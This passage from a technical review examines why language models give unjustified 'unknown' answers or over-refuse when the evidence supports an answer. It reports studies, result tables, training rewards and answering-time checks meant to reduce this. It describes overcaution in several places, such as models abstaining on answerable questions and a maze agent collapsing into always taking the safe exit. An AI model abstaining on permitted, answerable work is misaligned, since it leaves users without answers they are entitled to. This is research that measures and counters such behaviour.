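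This would also explain why the models in Ling and colleagues' study, when asked why they had abstained, nearly always cited insufficient information and not their own difficulty. A model that treats its failure to find a proof as evidence that none exists would give the same reason. The original prompt had also defined the third answer as "undetermined given the facts", so this reason largely repeats the model's original answer.

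Hosseini and colleagues provide evidence that models give up on long searches even without an "unknown" option. They gave four models 150 stated preferences among 100 items and asked which of two items was preferred. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. The answerable questions required a chain of preferences like this one, but of length nine. In the other questions, no chain connected the two items. The models either replied freely or chose from a list that included "not enough information to decide". The table shows how often they were right.

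| Model | Answer exists: free reply | Answer exists: option offered | No answer: free reply | No answer: option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did badly on the long chains whether or not "unknown" was offered as an option. They stopped searching too early and declared the items incomparable. With free replies, GPT-5.2 was right every time on chains of length three, 80% of the time at length five and 17% at length nine. Abstention can therefore increase with chain length even when "unknown" is not offered.

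Claude's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 100% to 33% when "unknown" was offered, which is the best evidence that the option itself matters. But Claude may not have found all the chains even without the option. When it replied freely about pairs with no answer, it always picked an item, usually by a rule of thumb such as counting how many other items each one beat. The same rule may have given it correct answers on the answerable pairs. Gemini became perfect at recognising missing information without losing any correct answers, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Each percentage is based on only about 30 questions.

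In a harder task, Gemini had to match two groups of ten according to their preferences under a strict stability rule, and some of the problems had no valid matching. Allowing it to return an empty answer raised its success at recognising these problems from 0% to 70%, but lowered its success on solvable ones from 90% to 70%.

### Evidence from reasoning traces and layers

If models were finding answers and then overriding them with "Unknown", those answers might still appear in their written reasoning. Ling and colleagues used a small classifier to judge whether each reasoning trace supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. Across all the logic problems, the classifier failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of traces without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. The models' accuracy fell much more, by 19.8 points. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning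 stayed mostly intact while the final answer changed.

The traces that ended in "Unknown" are much weaker evidence. The classifier marked 40.6% of them as reaching the correct label, 37.4% as reaching the opposite label and 22.1% as reaching neither. If models usually worked out the answer before discarding it, correct conclusions should greatly outnumber opposite ones. But correct conclusions made up 52% of the conclusions the classifier identified, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that every abstention hides a recoverable answer.

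The classifier also makes mistakes. It could process only short stretches of text, so the researchers split long traces into parts and used the part with the strongest verdict, which may not contain the model's conclusion. They don't report its error rate on traces that people had labelled, so the 34.4% could include traces it misclassified as well as poor reasoning.

In one of the researchers' own examples, the premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone", and the question is whether he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that the premises don't prove that he is one, and answered "Uncertain". The classifier labeled this reasoning as reaching the correct answer, "false", and the researchers agreed. But failing to prove a statement is different from disproving it. "False" follows only if "either... or" means that Jack can't be both. The model never used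 that premise to rule out the phone, so its "Uncertain" followed from its incomplete reasoning.

In a second test, the researchers examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model that processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, they converted the model's internal activations into the probabilities it would give to "proved", "disproved" and "unknown" if it had to answer at that point. Offering "unknown" as an option raised its score sharply only in the last eight of the 33 layers. The rise was largest in the instruction-tuned version, smaller in the untuned version and very small in a version trained by reinforcement learning.

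This shows where the model comes to favour the word "unknown", but not that it had the right answer earlier. The researchers did not look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers. Scores for "unknown" were also similar on abstained problems and on problems that the model got wrong without the option, so they are little help in telling whether the model withheld an answer or failed to derive one. The model also had to answer in one word, with no written reasoning.

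### Tests and forms with an "unknown" box

The models in Ling and colleagues' study chose "Unknown" more often when it was correct. On 600 further problems from FLD and FOLIO that were undetermined, they chose it 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on problems with an answer. Without the option, they would have been wrong on all 600.

At these rates, about 71% of a model's "unknown" replies will be justified if half the questions have an answer, but only about 22% if nine in ten do. A company that uses a form to extract facts from contracts could easily be in the second situation, so it should not assume a blank field means the contract doesn't contain the fact.

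Anyone building a test or form with an "unknown" box should run the same questions with and without it. If accuracy on answerable questions is much higher without the box, some of the abstentions are avoidable. The comparison needs a correction for guessing, particularly when there are only two other answers. A third version can separate the effect of the box from the effect of knowing that an answer exists:

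| Version | Answers offered | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True, false | None |
| 2 | True, false, unknown | None |
| 3 | True, false, unknown | "The premises prove the statement either true or false." |

If version 3 brings accuracy back to the level of version 1, the model was probably ending its search too early. If it still often chooses "unknown" despite the instruction, the "unknown" box itself is a more likely cause. Version 3 is only for diagnosis, since in ordinary use nobody knows in advance that the evidence contains the answer.

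The test also needs questions for which "unknown" is right, because otherwise version 1 will always look best. Models often fail on these. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". They still picked a wrong answer between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only about five percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's 63% abstention rate with the correct answer present therefore mostly reflected a general reluctance to answer, which a test would have missed without paired questions that differ in whether the correct answer is present.

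The wording should also specify what "unknown" means. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* uses one prompt telling models to abstain if they are unsure and another telling them to abstain if none of the choices is correct. A model that can't finish a calculation should abstain under the first instruction but not under the second. Offering "the document does not settle this" and "could not work it out" as separate options can avoid the ambiguity.

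## How training affects abstention on answerable questions

Developers teach a model to abstain by setting "I don't know" as the target reply to practice questions or by rewarding that reply. If they do this both when evidence is missing and when the model finds a question hard, the model may learn to abstain on difficult questions. Instruction tuning alone can also raise abstention, as Ling and colleagues found in the smaller Gemma models.

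### How a faulty label teaches the wrong rule

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer pairs each question with a target reply and adjusts the model to make that reply more likely. The adjustment also affects similar questions. A common recipe called *R-tuning* finds the questions that the model gets wrong and sets "I don't know" as their target. Applied to the sales table, it could produce these targets:

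| Question | Model's first answer | R-tuning target | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did North sell in the second year? | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| By what percentage did combined sales grow? | 18.75% | "I don't know" | 20% |
| How much profit did the regions make? | 40 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The three R-tuning targets fit the rule "abstain when no cell contains the answer" but not "abstain when a necessary figure is missing", because no figure is missing for the growth question. A model that learns the first rule will abstain on every growth question, including those it could have answered correctly. Labels from a string search teach the same rule.

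*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes how such labels conflict. In Llama 3 8B's internal representations, exam questions with "I don't know" as the target overlapped heavily with questions that kept their answers. When two questions have similar representations but different targets, training the model to answer "I don't know" to one can make it abstain on the other. Those exam questions tested memory, and the problem may be worse for tables, since the growth and profit questions share a table and much of their wording.

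A single label also discards information that the model may already have. Wagner's classifiers could distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model got wrong, and Wagner proposes setting separate limits for the two kinds of error.

### Refusal training with and without a helpful document

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested R-tuning and four alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B, using simple factual questions that a single document can answer. R-tuning used no documents. The alternatives put documents in the training prompts:

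- irrelevant documents only, with "I don't know" as the target if the model did not know the answer from memory
- helpful documents only, with the correct answer as the target
- helpful and irrelevant documents together, with the correct answer as the target
- a combination of the first and third sets.

The study then tested each model with ten irrelevant documents, and with one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. The last column below combines the published refusal rates with the accuracy of the answers given.

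| Training | Refused: no helpful document | Refused: one helpful document | Correct: one helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 71.7% | 7.0% | 79.3% |
| Irrelevant documents | 42.3% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| Helpful documents | 0% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Helpful and irrelevant together | 0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Combination | 6.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

The study concludes that R-tuning makes over-refusal worse. Its main evidence is that, without a helpful document, the model refused 67.8% of the questions it could answer from memory, up from 35.5% before R-tuning. If the model is meant to answer only from the documents, however, R-tuning improved its behaviour in this condition.

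When the prompt includes one helpful document, the evidence contains the answer to every question, so any "unknown" answer is unjustified. R-tuning raised the rate of these answers from 0% to 7.0%, and training on irrelevant documents raised it to 23.0%. The study's own over-refusal rate for the second method is lower, at 17.1%. That rate treats a refusal as correct whenever the model did not know the answer from memory, even if the answer was in the prompt, and the study advises interpreting these scores with caution.

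Training on irrelevant documents probably did the most harm because the documents never helped, so the model could learn to rely on its memory and ignore the prompt. Models trained on the two sets with only correct answers as targets never gave an unjustified "unknown" answer, but they also never refused when all ten documents were useless. All five kinds of training left the model less accurate than the untuned model when a helpful document was present.

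### Relabelling a fifth of the training examples

Joren and colleagues tried a simpler approach on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 3 7B. They took 2,000 questions with retrieved passages from each of two datasets, MuSiQue and HotPotQA, and made three training sets from each. The first kept all the correct answers. The second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know". The third also replaced 400 answers, but only on questions whose passages their automatic rater had judged insufficient.

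Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

| Training | Llama, MuSiQue | Llama, HotPotQA | Mistral, MuSiQue | Mistral, HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 / 53.6 / 26.8 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 22.8 | 28.8 / 11.8 / 59.4 | 46.6 / 9.2 / 44.2 |
| All answers kept | 29.2 / 31.4 / 39.4 | 39.4 / 27.6 / 33.0 | 31.4 / 0 / 68.6 | 43.4 / 0 / 56.6 |
| 20% "I don't know", random | 26.8 / 37.2 / 36.0 | 39.2 / 28.6 / 32.2 | 23.0 / 1.2 / 75.8 | 41.6 / 0.8 / 57.6 |
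| 20% "I don't know", insufficient | 25.0 / 38.8 / 36.2 | 38.0 / 30.4 / 31.6 | 23.0 / 2.2 / 74.8 | 41.2 / 2.0 / 56.8 |

Adding "I don't know" examples increased abstention compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but in every case the model still abstained less than it had before any fine-tuning. Joren and colleagues had expected it to abstain more than the untuned model. The many training examples with answers evidently had a stronger effect than the 400 "I don't know" examples.

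Relabelling questions with insufficient context instead of random questions made little difference. On MuSiQue, Llama abstained on 37.2% of questions after random relabelling and 38.8% after targeted relabelling. One likely reason is that even the targeted set contained conflicting examples. If 55.4% of the 2,000 training questions had insufficient context, as in the sample that the researchers examined, then about 1,108 did. Relabelling 400 of them left about 700 that still trained the model to give an answer the context did not support.

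In the random set, by the same estimate, nearly 180 of the 400 "I don't know" labels were on questions with sufficient context, so they trained the model to give unjustified "unknown" answers. The results don't show how often it did so after training, because they combine questions with sufficient and insufficient context. Mistral's results are still discouraging, because on MuSiQue it gave correct answers about eight percentage points less often than with ordinary fine-tuning and abstained only slightly more.

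The share of "I don't know" examples in the training data also affects how often a model answers answerable questions. Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026), in *FinRAG-12B*, trained a banking assistant on customers' questions, using "I don't know" as the target when the retrieved text was on topic but insufficient. They varied the share of these examples from 10% to 30% and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the answerable questions. The 22% figure is ambiguous, because the final set had 17,795 such examples and 80,853 others, which is 22 per hundred other examples but 18% of the total.

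On 258 test questions, the model abstained 4.3% of the time before training and 12.0% after, while GPT-4.1 abstained 20.2% of the time. Katerenchuk and colleagues call GPT-4.1's rate over-refusal, but a total abstention rate does not show how many abstentions were unjustified. The untrained model also had the best combined score for answering correctly and not leaving answerable questions unanswered (0.964, against 0.936 after training).

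### Penalising abstention on answerable questions

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several replies to each practice question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The developer can therefore reward the same reply differently depending on the question.

*Abstain-R1* does this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. About 70% of the questions in this stage were answerable.

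| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly names what is missing | −1 | 1 |

To see what the penalty does, suppose the model believes that a question has probability u of being unanswerable, and that if it is answerable, its own answer has probability q of being right. Answering has an expected reward of (1 − u)q. If the model can name what is missing, abstaining has an expected reward of u − b(1 − u), where b is the penalty. Abstaining is better when

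u > (q + b) ÷ (1 + q + b).

| Chance of getting an answerable question right (q) | Abstain above this u, no penalty | Abstain above this u, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 52% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 90% | 47% | 66% |

Without the penalty, a model facing a hard calculation should abstain if it estimates even a 9% chance that a figure is missing. The penalty raises that threshold to 52%, so difficulty has much less influence on the decision. It also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores 0 and an "I don't know" scores −1.

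The experimental results match this calculation. Before the reinforcement stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 4,600 worked examples, some answerable and some not. The table also shows what happened when they left out a stage or changed the penalty.

| Training | Correct on answerable | False-unknown rate | Abstained on unanswerable | Abstained and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
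| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Both, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Both, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The penalty cut the false-unknown rate from 36.2% to 20.4%. The finished model recognised unanswerable questions far better than the original, and its false-unknown rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher. The version trained with reinforcement alone reduced both errors and is arguably the best on those two measures, but it seldom identified what was missing.

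Teaching abstention still lowered accuracy on answerable questions. The model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about ten points more than the finished model, and almost never abstained on them. The gains were also smaller on a test not used in training, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and the false-unknown rate rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

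*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a similar reward, again with −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. It also trains the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. Because that decision comes first, the model is less likely to mistake a failed calculation for missing evidence.

### Writing a judgment of each document first

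In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues trained models to assess the evidence in writing before replying. In this *trace*, the model marks each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant. It then describes how the documents relate, for example as complementary or conflicting, and finally answers with citations or refuses.

The researchers included the middle mark, "partially supports", because a choice between only "useful" and "useless" leads models to refuse whenever no single document settles the question. In the sales table, neither region's row gives the combined growth rate, but the two rows together determine it, so an "unknown" answer would be unjustified.

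They trained four open models on 862 examples and tested them on 608 answerable questions and 128 with insufficient documents. Across three prompts of different lengths, the trained models refused 89.8% to 100% of the questions with insufficient documents and 1.0% to 12.0% of the answerable ones, depending on the model, the prompt and the source of the questions. The table shows the results with the longest prompt, which states the refusal rule in full. Its answerable columns pool the published rates for the two sources.

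| Model | Insufficient, refused: before | Insufficient, refused: after | Answerable, refused: before | Answerable, refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 96.1% | 27.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4% | 98.4% | 12.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.2% | 100% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.2% | 100% | 2.8% | 8.9% |

Training reduced both unjustified and missed refusals in the first two models. In the other two, which had rarely refused anything before training, it eliminated missed refusals but increased unjustified ones by three to six percentage points.

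To find out what the trace itself added, Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on the same examples with only the final answer or refusal as the target. With a 40-word prompt, the trace versions did better on both errors:

| Model and target | False-unknown rate | Missed-unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trace | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer only | 8.7% | 16.4% |
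| Qwen2.5-7B, trace | 3.0% | 10.2% |

This is the best evidence here that a change in training can reduce both errors at once. But the trace versions also had 3% to 6% more source examples, as well as extra exercises such as judging documents without answering. Those exercises may account for part of the gain. The trace also makes replies about ten times longer.

A more serious weakness of the test is that all 128 insufficient cases came from one existing collection, which also supplied refusal examples for training, while the answerable cases came from elsewhere. The insufficient cases even kept the collection's format for web addresses, so a model could have learned to recognise the collection without judging the evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the answerable questions that the trained models refused tended to have fewer supporting documents. Matched pairs of answerable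 and insufficient cases would settle the matter. The test also contains few questions that require calculation, so a false-unknown rate of 3% may not hold for financial tables.

### Rewards based on the chance of success

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for abstention in a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of

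p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Answering is therefore better only when p is above 0.5, the same threshold as with a price of 1 on wrong answers.

Reflection used this reward only for questions that the model had to answer from memory, such as the year a photographer opened a studio. Every question had a known answer, and the developers removed any with false premises. As intended, confident errors became less common, while accuracy on questions that the model already knew stayed roughly stable. When the model abstained on a test question at low reasoning effort, it gave a wrong answer at high effort 41% of the time before training and 12% afterwards.

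On the sales table, training with the same reward would favour an unjustified "unknown" from a model with 40% confidence in its growth calculation, because the expected reward would be 0.4 for answering and 0.5 for abstaining. Abstaining on the profit question would also earn 0.5, so this reward, like a score of 0 for every "unknown", does not distinguish justified from unjustified abstention.

Reflection tried to keep this caution from spreading. These questions made up about 3% of the reinforcement training, and a hedged answer earned the same 0.5 reward as an abstention, partly to avoid over-refusal on other tasks. Separate exercises with supplied documents included questions requiring four to seven steps of retrieval or calculation. In some exercises, a judge model checked that the documents supported each claim and that the reply addressed the whole request, so a needless "unknown" would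 presumably have scored badly. The trained model scored 67% on LongBench-v2, a long-document test, but this accuracy score does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers.

Other methods base the reward for abstaining on how often the model succeeds at each question. In *TIAR*, abstaining earns 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, also rewards abstention more when the estimated chance of success is low, but lowers that reward if the model starts refusing too often. Lowering the reward may prevent widespread over-refusal, but neither method can tell whether the model failed because the calculation was hard or because the evidence lacked a necessary figure.

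*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* shows how much abstention on answerable questions such rewards can produce. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, its most cautious model gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to be correct, and its rate of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Since the second model was right at most 20.9% of the time, the cautious one was right at most 17.8% of the time and abstained on at least 73.3% of the problems. Most of these abstentions are probably better than the errors they replaced, but every AIME problem has an answer, so they reflect the model's limits rather than missing information in the problem.

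Rewards for abstention can also go badly wrong during training. In a maze task from the same study, a program could try for a distant goal or take a safe exit worth 0.4. Under two standard training methods, it soon took the exit every time. Early on, it reached the goal too rarely to earn 0.4 on average, and once it had stopped trying, it had no successes to learn from. The study's remedy is to maximise

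(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(1 − chance of error),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to try. This prevents collapse into constant abstention, but it does not teach the model to separate difficulty from missing evidence.

### Designs that reduce both errors

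Only two training designs show evidence of reducing both wrong answers and unjustified abstentions: reinforcement learning with a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, and training on written judgments of the evidence. Neither did so in every version or model, and both need labels for whether the evidence is sufficient. R-tuning and rewards based on success don't need these labels, but they mainly trade wrong answers for abstentions, as does changing the share of "I don't know" examples in the training data.

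For tables, a sensible design would combine the two and use matched pairs. The target would be the derivation and "20%" when the model sees the full sales table, and "unknown" followed by the name of the missing figure when South's second-year figure is deleted. If the model failed to calculate the 20%, the developer would keep it as the target. If the model still could not do the calculation, it should learn to reply "I could not work this out" rather than "unknown". The experiments with *Abstain-R1* and with traces support parts of this design, but they did not test all of it on tables that require calculation.

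## Checks at answering time that reduce unjustified "unknown" answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add steps that check its answers. Some steps re-examine an "unknown" and try to replace it with an answer. Others examine a definite answer and may replace it with "unknown", which can introduce new unjustified "unknown" answers.

### A second look at every "unknown"

When the model abstains, a program can send the question back with a more specific task:

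1. Ask the model which facts it would need to work out the answer.
2. Search all the evidence for each of those facts.
3. If a fact is not there, ask whether other facts determine it.
4. If every fact is available, have the model write the calculation as code, run the code, and return the result with its inputs.
5. If a fact is still missing, keep the "unknown" and name that fact.

On the sales table, the procedure should treat the two questions differently:

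| Step | Growth question | Profit question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts needed | Combined sales in each year | Second-year sales and costs |
| Found in the table | North's and South's sales in each year | Sales only |
| Can the rest be calculated? | Yes: 120 + 80 and 150 + 90 | No, nothing in the table determines costs |
| Code | (240 - 200) / 200 | None |
| Reply | 20% | "Unknown: the table does not give costs" |

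The check can fail if the first step is worded only as "What is missing?", because the model may reply "the growth rate". A search will then find no cell that contains a growth rate, and the unjustified "unknown" will remain.

Only abstentions require extra calls. Suppose a second look takes three extra calls and 90% of questions are answerable. Model A from the scoring example abstains on 10.5% of questions, so its average rises from 1 call per question to about 1.3. Model B abstains on 48%, so its average rises to about 2.4.

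Published tests cover parts of this procedure. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, had Llama 3.1 8B state five times what information a passage lacked. Their program picked the statement most similar in meaning to the others, and GPT-4o then looked for the supposedly missing information in the passage. If GPT-4o found it, the program labelled the passage sufficient. The repetition guards against chance differences between runs. For example, one passage says that Metallica's tour raised the band's 2004 earnings to $43.1 million. For a question about how much the tour earned, the passage was judged insufficient in one run and sufficient in another.

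The table compares this method with a single direct judgment of sufficiency by GPT-4o.

| Questions | Direct judgment | Name the gap, then check |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, answerable set | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| News articles (BBC) | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The losses came from a lenient check, which accepted reasonable inferences. When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to require explicit matches, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. But every FaithEval passage they used lacks the answer, so a stricter check can only improve accuracy there. They don't report how the stricter check affected the gains on MuSiQue and the news articles, and it would probably reject the growth calculation. The method uses five calls to a small model and one to a large one.

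### Code and further searches

A model may abstain because it has the figures but can't complete the arithmetic, and code removes that reason. *TableRouter* (2026) tested 45 questions, nearly all of them counts, for which the prompt already held every necessary row. When computed counts, sums and averages were added, Qwen2.5-7B answered 18 more questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 more. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gained only three, which could be chance. The program supplied the statistics, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would write the right code itself.

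Models that write code make different mistakes from models that reason in text. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) compared a code-writing system with Table-R1, which reasons in text, on questions about Wikipedia tables. Both answered 2,783 questions correctly. The code-writing system alone solved another 315, including one where the correct average was 922 and Table-R1 answered 918.67, but Table-R1 alone solved 768. Code is therefore better as a second attempt after text reasoning than as a replacement for it.

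When a system searches for its evidence, the first search may miss the document that contains a needed fact. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one component reads the retrieved text and a draft reply, identifies what is missing and requests a new search for it. Asked which of the two most watched television finales was longer, and by how much, an ordinary system might report that it found no running times. The new system searches for them by title, finds running times of 150 and about 98 minutes, and subtracts. It answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. The published results don't show how much of this accuracy came from the check for missing facts, or how many of the errors were abstentions.

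### Why "check your answer" is not enough

Asking a model to check its answer again without giving it a specific task can make its answers worse. In their test of when a missing entry means "no", Min and colleagues added one of three instructions to a prompt that already stated the rule. Each cell gives the false-unknown rate, then the missed-unknown rate.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 12B |
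|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 13.2% / 26.9% | 19.6% / 13.3% | 5.4% / 44.6% |
| Review the first label | 42.3% / 8.8% | 13.1% / 16.6% | 2.0% / 51.8% |
| Default to "unknown" | 30.6% / 13.0% | 21.7% / 12.1% | 6.8% / 31.0% |
| Reason step by step | 4.4% / 27.9% | 7.8% / 12.4% | 4.9% / 24.8% |

Reviewing the label tripled Qwen's false-unknown rate but lowered the other two models' rates, and the missed-unknown rate moved in the opposite direction in each model. Nobody could predict the direction for a new model without testing it. Step-by-step reasoning did better, lowering the false-unknown rate in all three models and raising the missed-unknown rate in only one, by one point. It needs a longer reply but no extra call, so it is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

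### Asking about a statement and its negation

For true-or-false questions, logic provides a more exact check. If the premises prove a statement, they also refute its negation, so a model that labels one "true" and the other "unknown" has made a mistake. Huang and colleagues built a procedure on this relation:

1. Ask the model to label the statement true, false or unknown, and ask separately about its negation.
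2. If one label is "true" and the other "false", accept the label for the statement.
3. Ask again about each side labelled "unknown". If the model keeps that label, it must name the missing premise and, if possible, quote the text that shows the gap.
4. If one side now has a definite label and the other doesn't, use the definite one, reversing it if it belongs to the negation.
5. If both sides are still unknown, ask two yes-or-no questions: do the premises entail the statement, and do they entail its negation? One yes and one no settle the matter. Any other combination leaves "unknown" in place.
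6. If the two sides have definite labels that conflict, ask the model to choose between the two consistent results.

In the delivery van example, a model might answer "unknown" to "The van exceeded 70 km/h at some point" but label "The van never exceeded 70 km/h" false, because an average speed of 80 km/h rules it out. Step 4 then changes the answer for the original statement to "true". If the statement said 90 km/h instead of 70, a model that reasons correctly would answer no to both questions in step 5, and the answer would stay "unknown".

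Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on the 204 FOLIO puzzles. The premises settle the answer in 135 of them and leave it open in the other 69. These counts are calculated from their published rates.

| Model and method | Settled: correct | Settled: wrong | Settled: "unknown" | Open: "unknown" | Open: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one call | 69 | 10 | 56 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, full procedure | 78 | 8 | 49 | 61 | 8 |
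| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 30 | 7 | 98 | 56 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full procedure | 52 | 11 | 72 | 48 | 21 |

Overall accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Claude. GPT-5.2 improved without answering more of the open puzzles. Claude gained 22 correct answers but gave 12 more wrong ones, eight of them on open puzzles. The procedure left most of the unjustified "unknown" answers in place for both models, perhaps because the prompts did not allow written reasoning.

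The procedure averaged 4.36 calls per puzzle for GPT-5.2 and 4.91 for Claude, with a maximum of six. A justified "unknown" takes the most calls, because both sides must go through every stage before the program accepts it. The researchers did not compare the procedure with repeated attempts using the same number of calls. They did try a simpler three-call version on 500 training puzzles, but GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 63.2% and its share of "unknown" labels rose from 54.4% to 56.8%, so extra calls alone are not a remedy. Prompts that generally discouraged "unknown" were also unreliable and sometimes produced wrong answers to open puzzles.

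The test used logical formulas, which a program can negate by adding "NOT". Negating ordinary sentences is harder, and a question that asks for a number has no single negation to test.

### Selective answering

*Selective answering* separates producing an answer from deciding whether to show it. The model always proposes an answer, and a small statistical model then estimates whether that answer is right. Joren and colleagues gave the small model two inputs: the language model's own confidence, and a label for whether the context was sufficient. It combines them by logistic regression, which can be written as

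chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)),

where sufficiency is 1 or 0, and a, b and c come from questions with known answers. The system shows the answer if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. With invented values of −3, 4 and 1 for a, b and c, and a threshold of 50%, it would work like this:

| Confidence | Context label | Estimated chance of being right | Result |
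|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Sufficient | 60% | Answer |
| 60% | Insufficient | 35% | "Unknown" |
| 90% | Insufficient | 65% | Answer |

The last row shows why the method doesn't abstain on every "insufficient" label. Models answer many of these questions correctly, and a rule that always abstained would discard those answers. If the model may use only the documents, answers from memory should be discarded anyway, but the rule would also discard sound derivations that the rater had mislabelled, such as the one about cyclists.

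Using the sufficiency label together with confidence usually gave higher accuracy on answered questions than confidence alone at the same coverage. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, the gain was over five percentage points at about 70% coverage. For Gemma 2 27B on the same questions, it was over ten points at the strictest threshold. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of questions right, the label did not improve accuracy.

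The label came from a 24-billion-parameter model that processed the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled it sufficient if any single chunk was. This design works poorly when an answer must be derived from facts in different chunks. If North's sales are in one chunk and South's in another, neither chunk is enough to answer the growth question, and the system may withhold a correct answer of 20%. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation. For closed models, the researchers used one prompt to request the two likeliest answers with their probabilities, but for open models they sampled 20 answers to each question and then asked the model five times whether they were correct.

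### A parallel check for contradictions

A separate check can also catch evidence that contradicts itself. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models short descriptions of American taxpayers and the relevant law, and asked for the tax due. They made 108 contradictory versions. In one, a woman files both jointly and separately in the same year, and GPT-5 mini still returned the $6,621 it had calculated from the consistent version.

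In a parallel call, the same model had to label the same material "none" (no defect), "missing" or "contradiction" instead of calculating anything. If it chose "contradiction", a program replaced the answer with an abstention.

| Model | Contradictory: abstained, solving only | Contradictory: abstained, with check | Clean: flagged as contradictory | Clean: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
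| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 4.4% | 0.0 |

The check raised abstention on contradictory cases to between 70.7% and 83.0%, using one extra call per question. But it can't reduce unjustified "unknown" answers, and every false alarm on a clean case risks adding one. The drop in accuracy understates this risk, because a false alarm doesn't lower accuracy when the original answer was already wrong. Claude lost no accuracy for this reason, even though the check flagged 4.4% of its clean cases.

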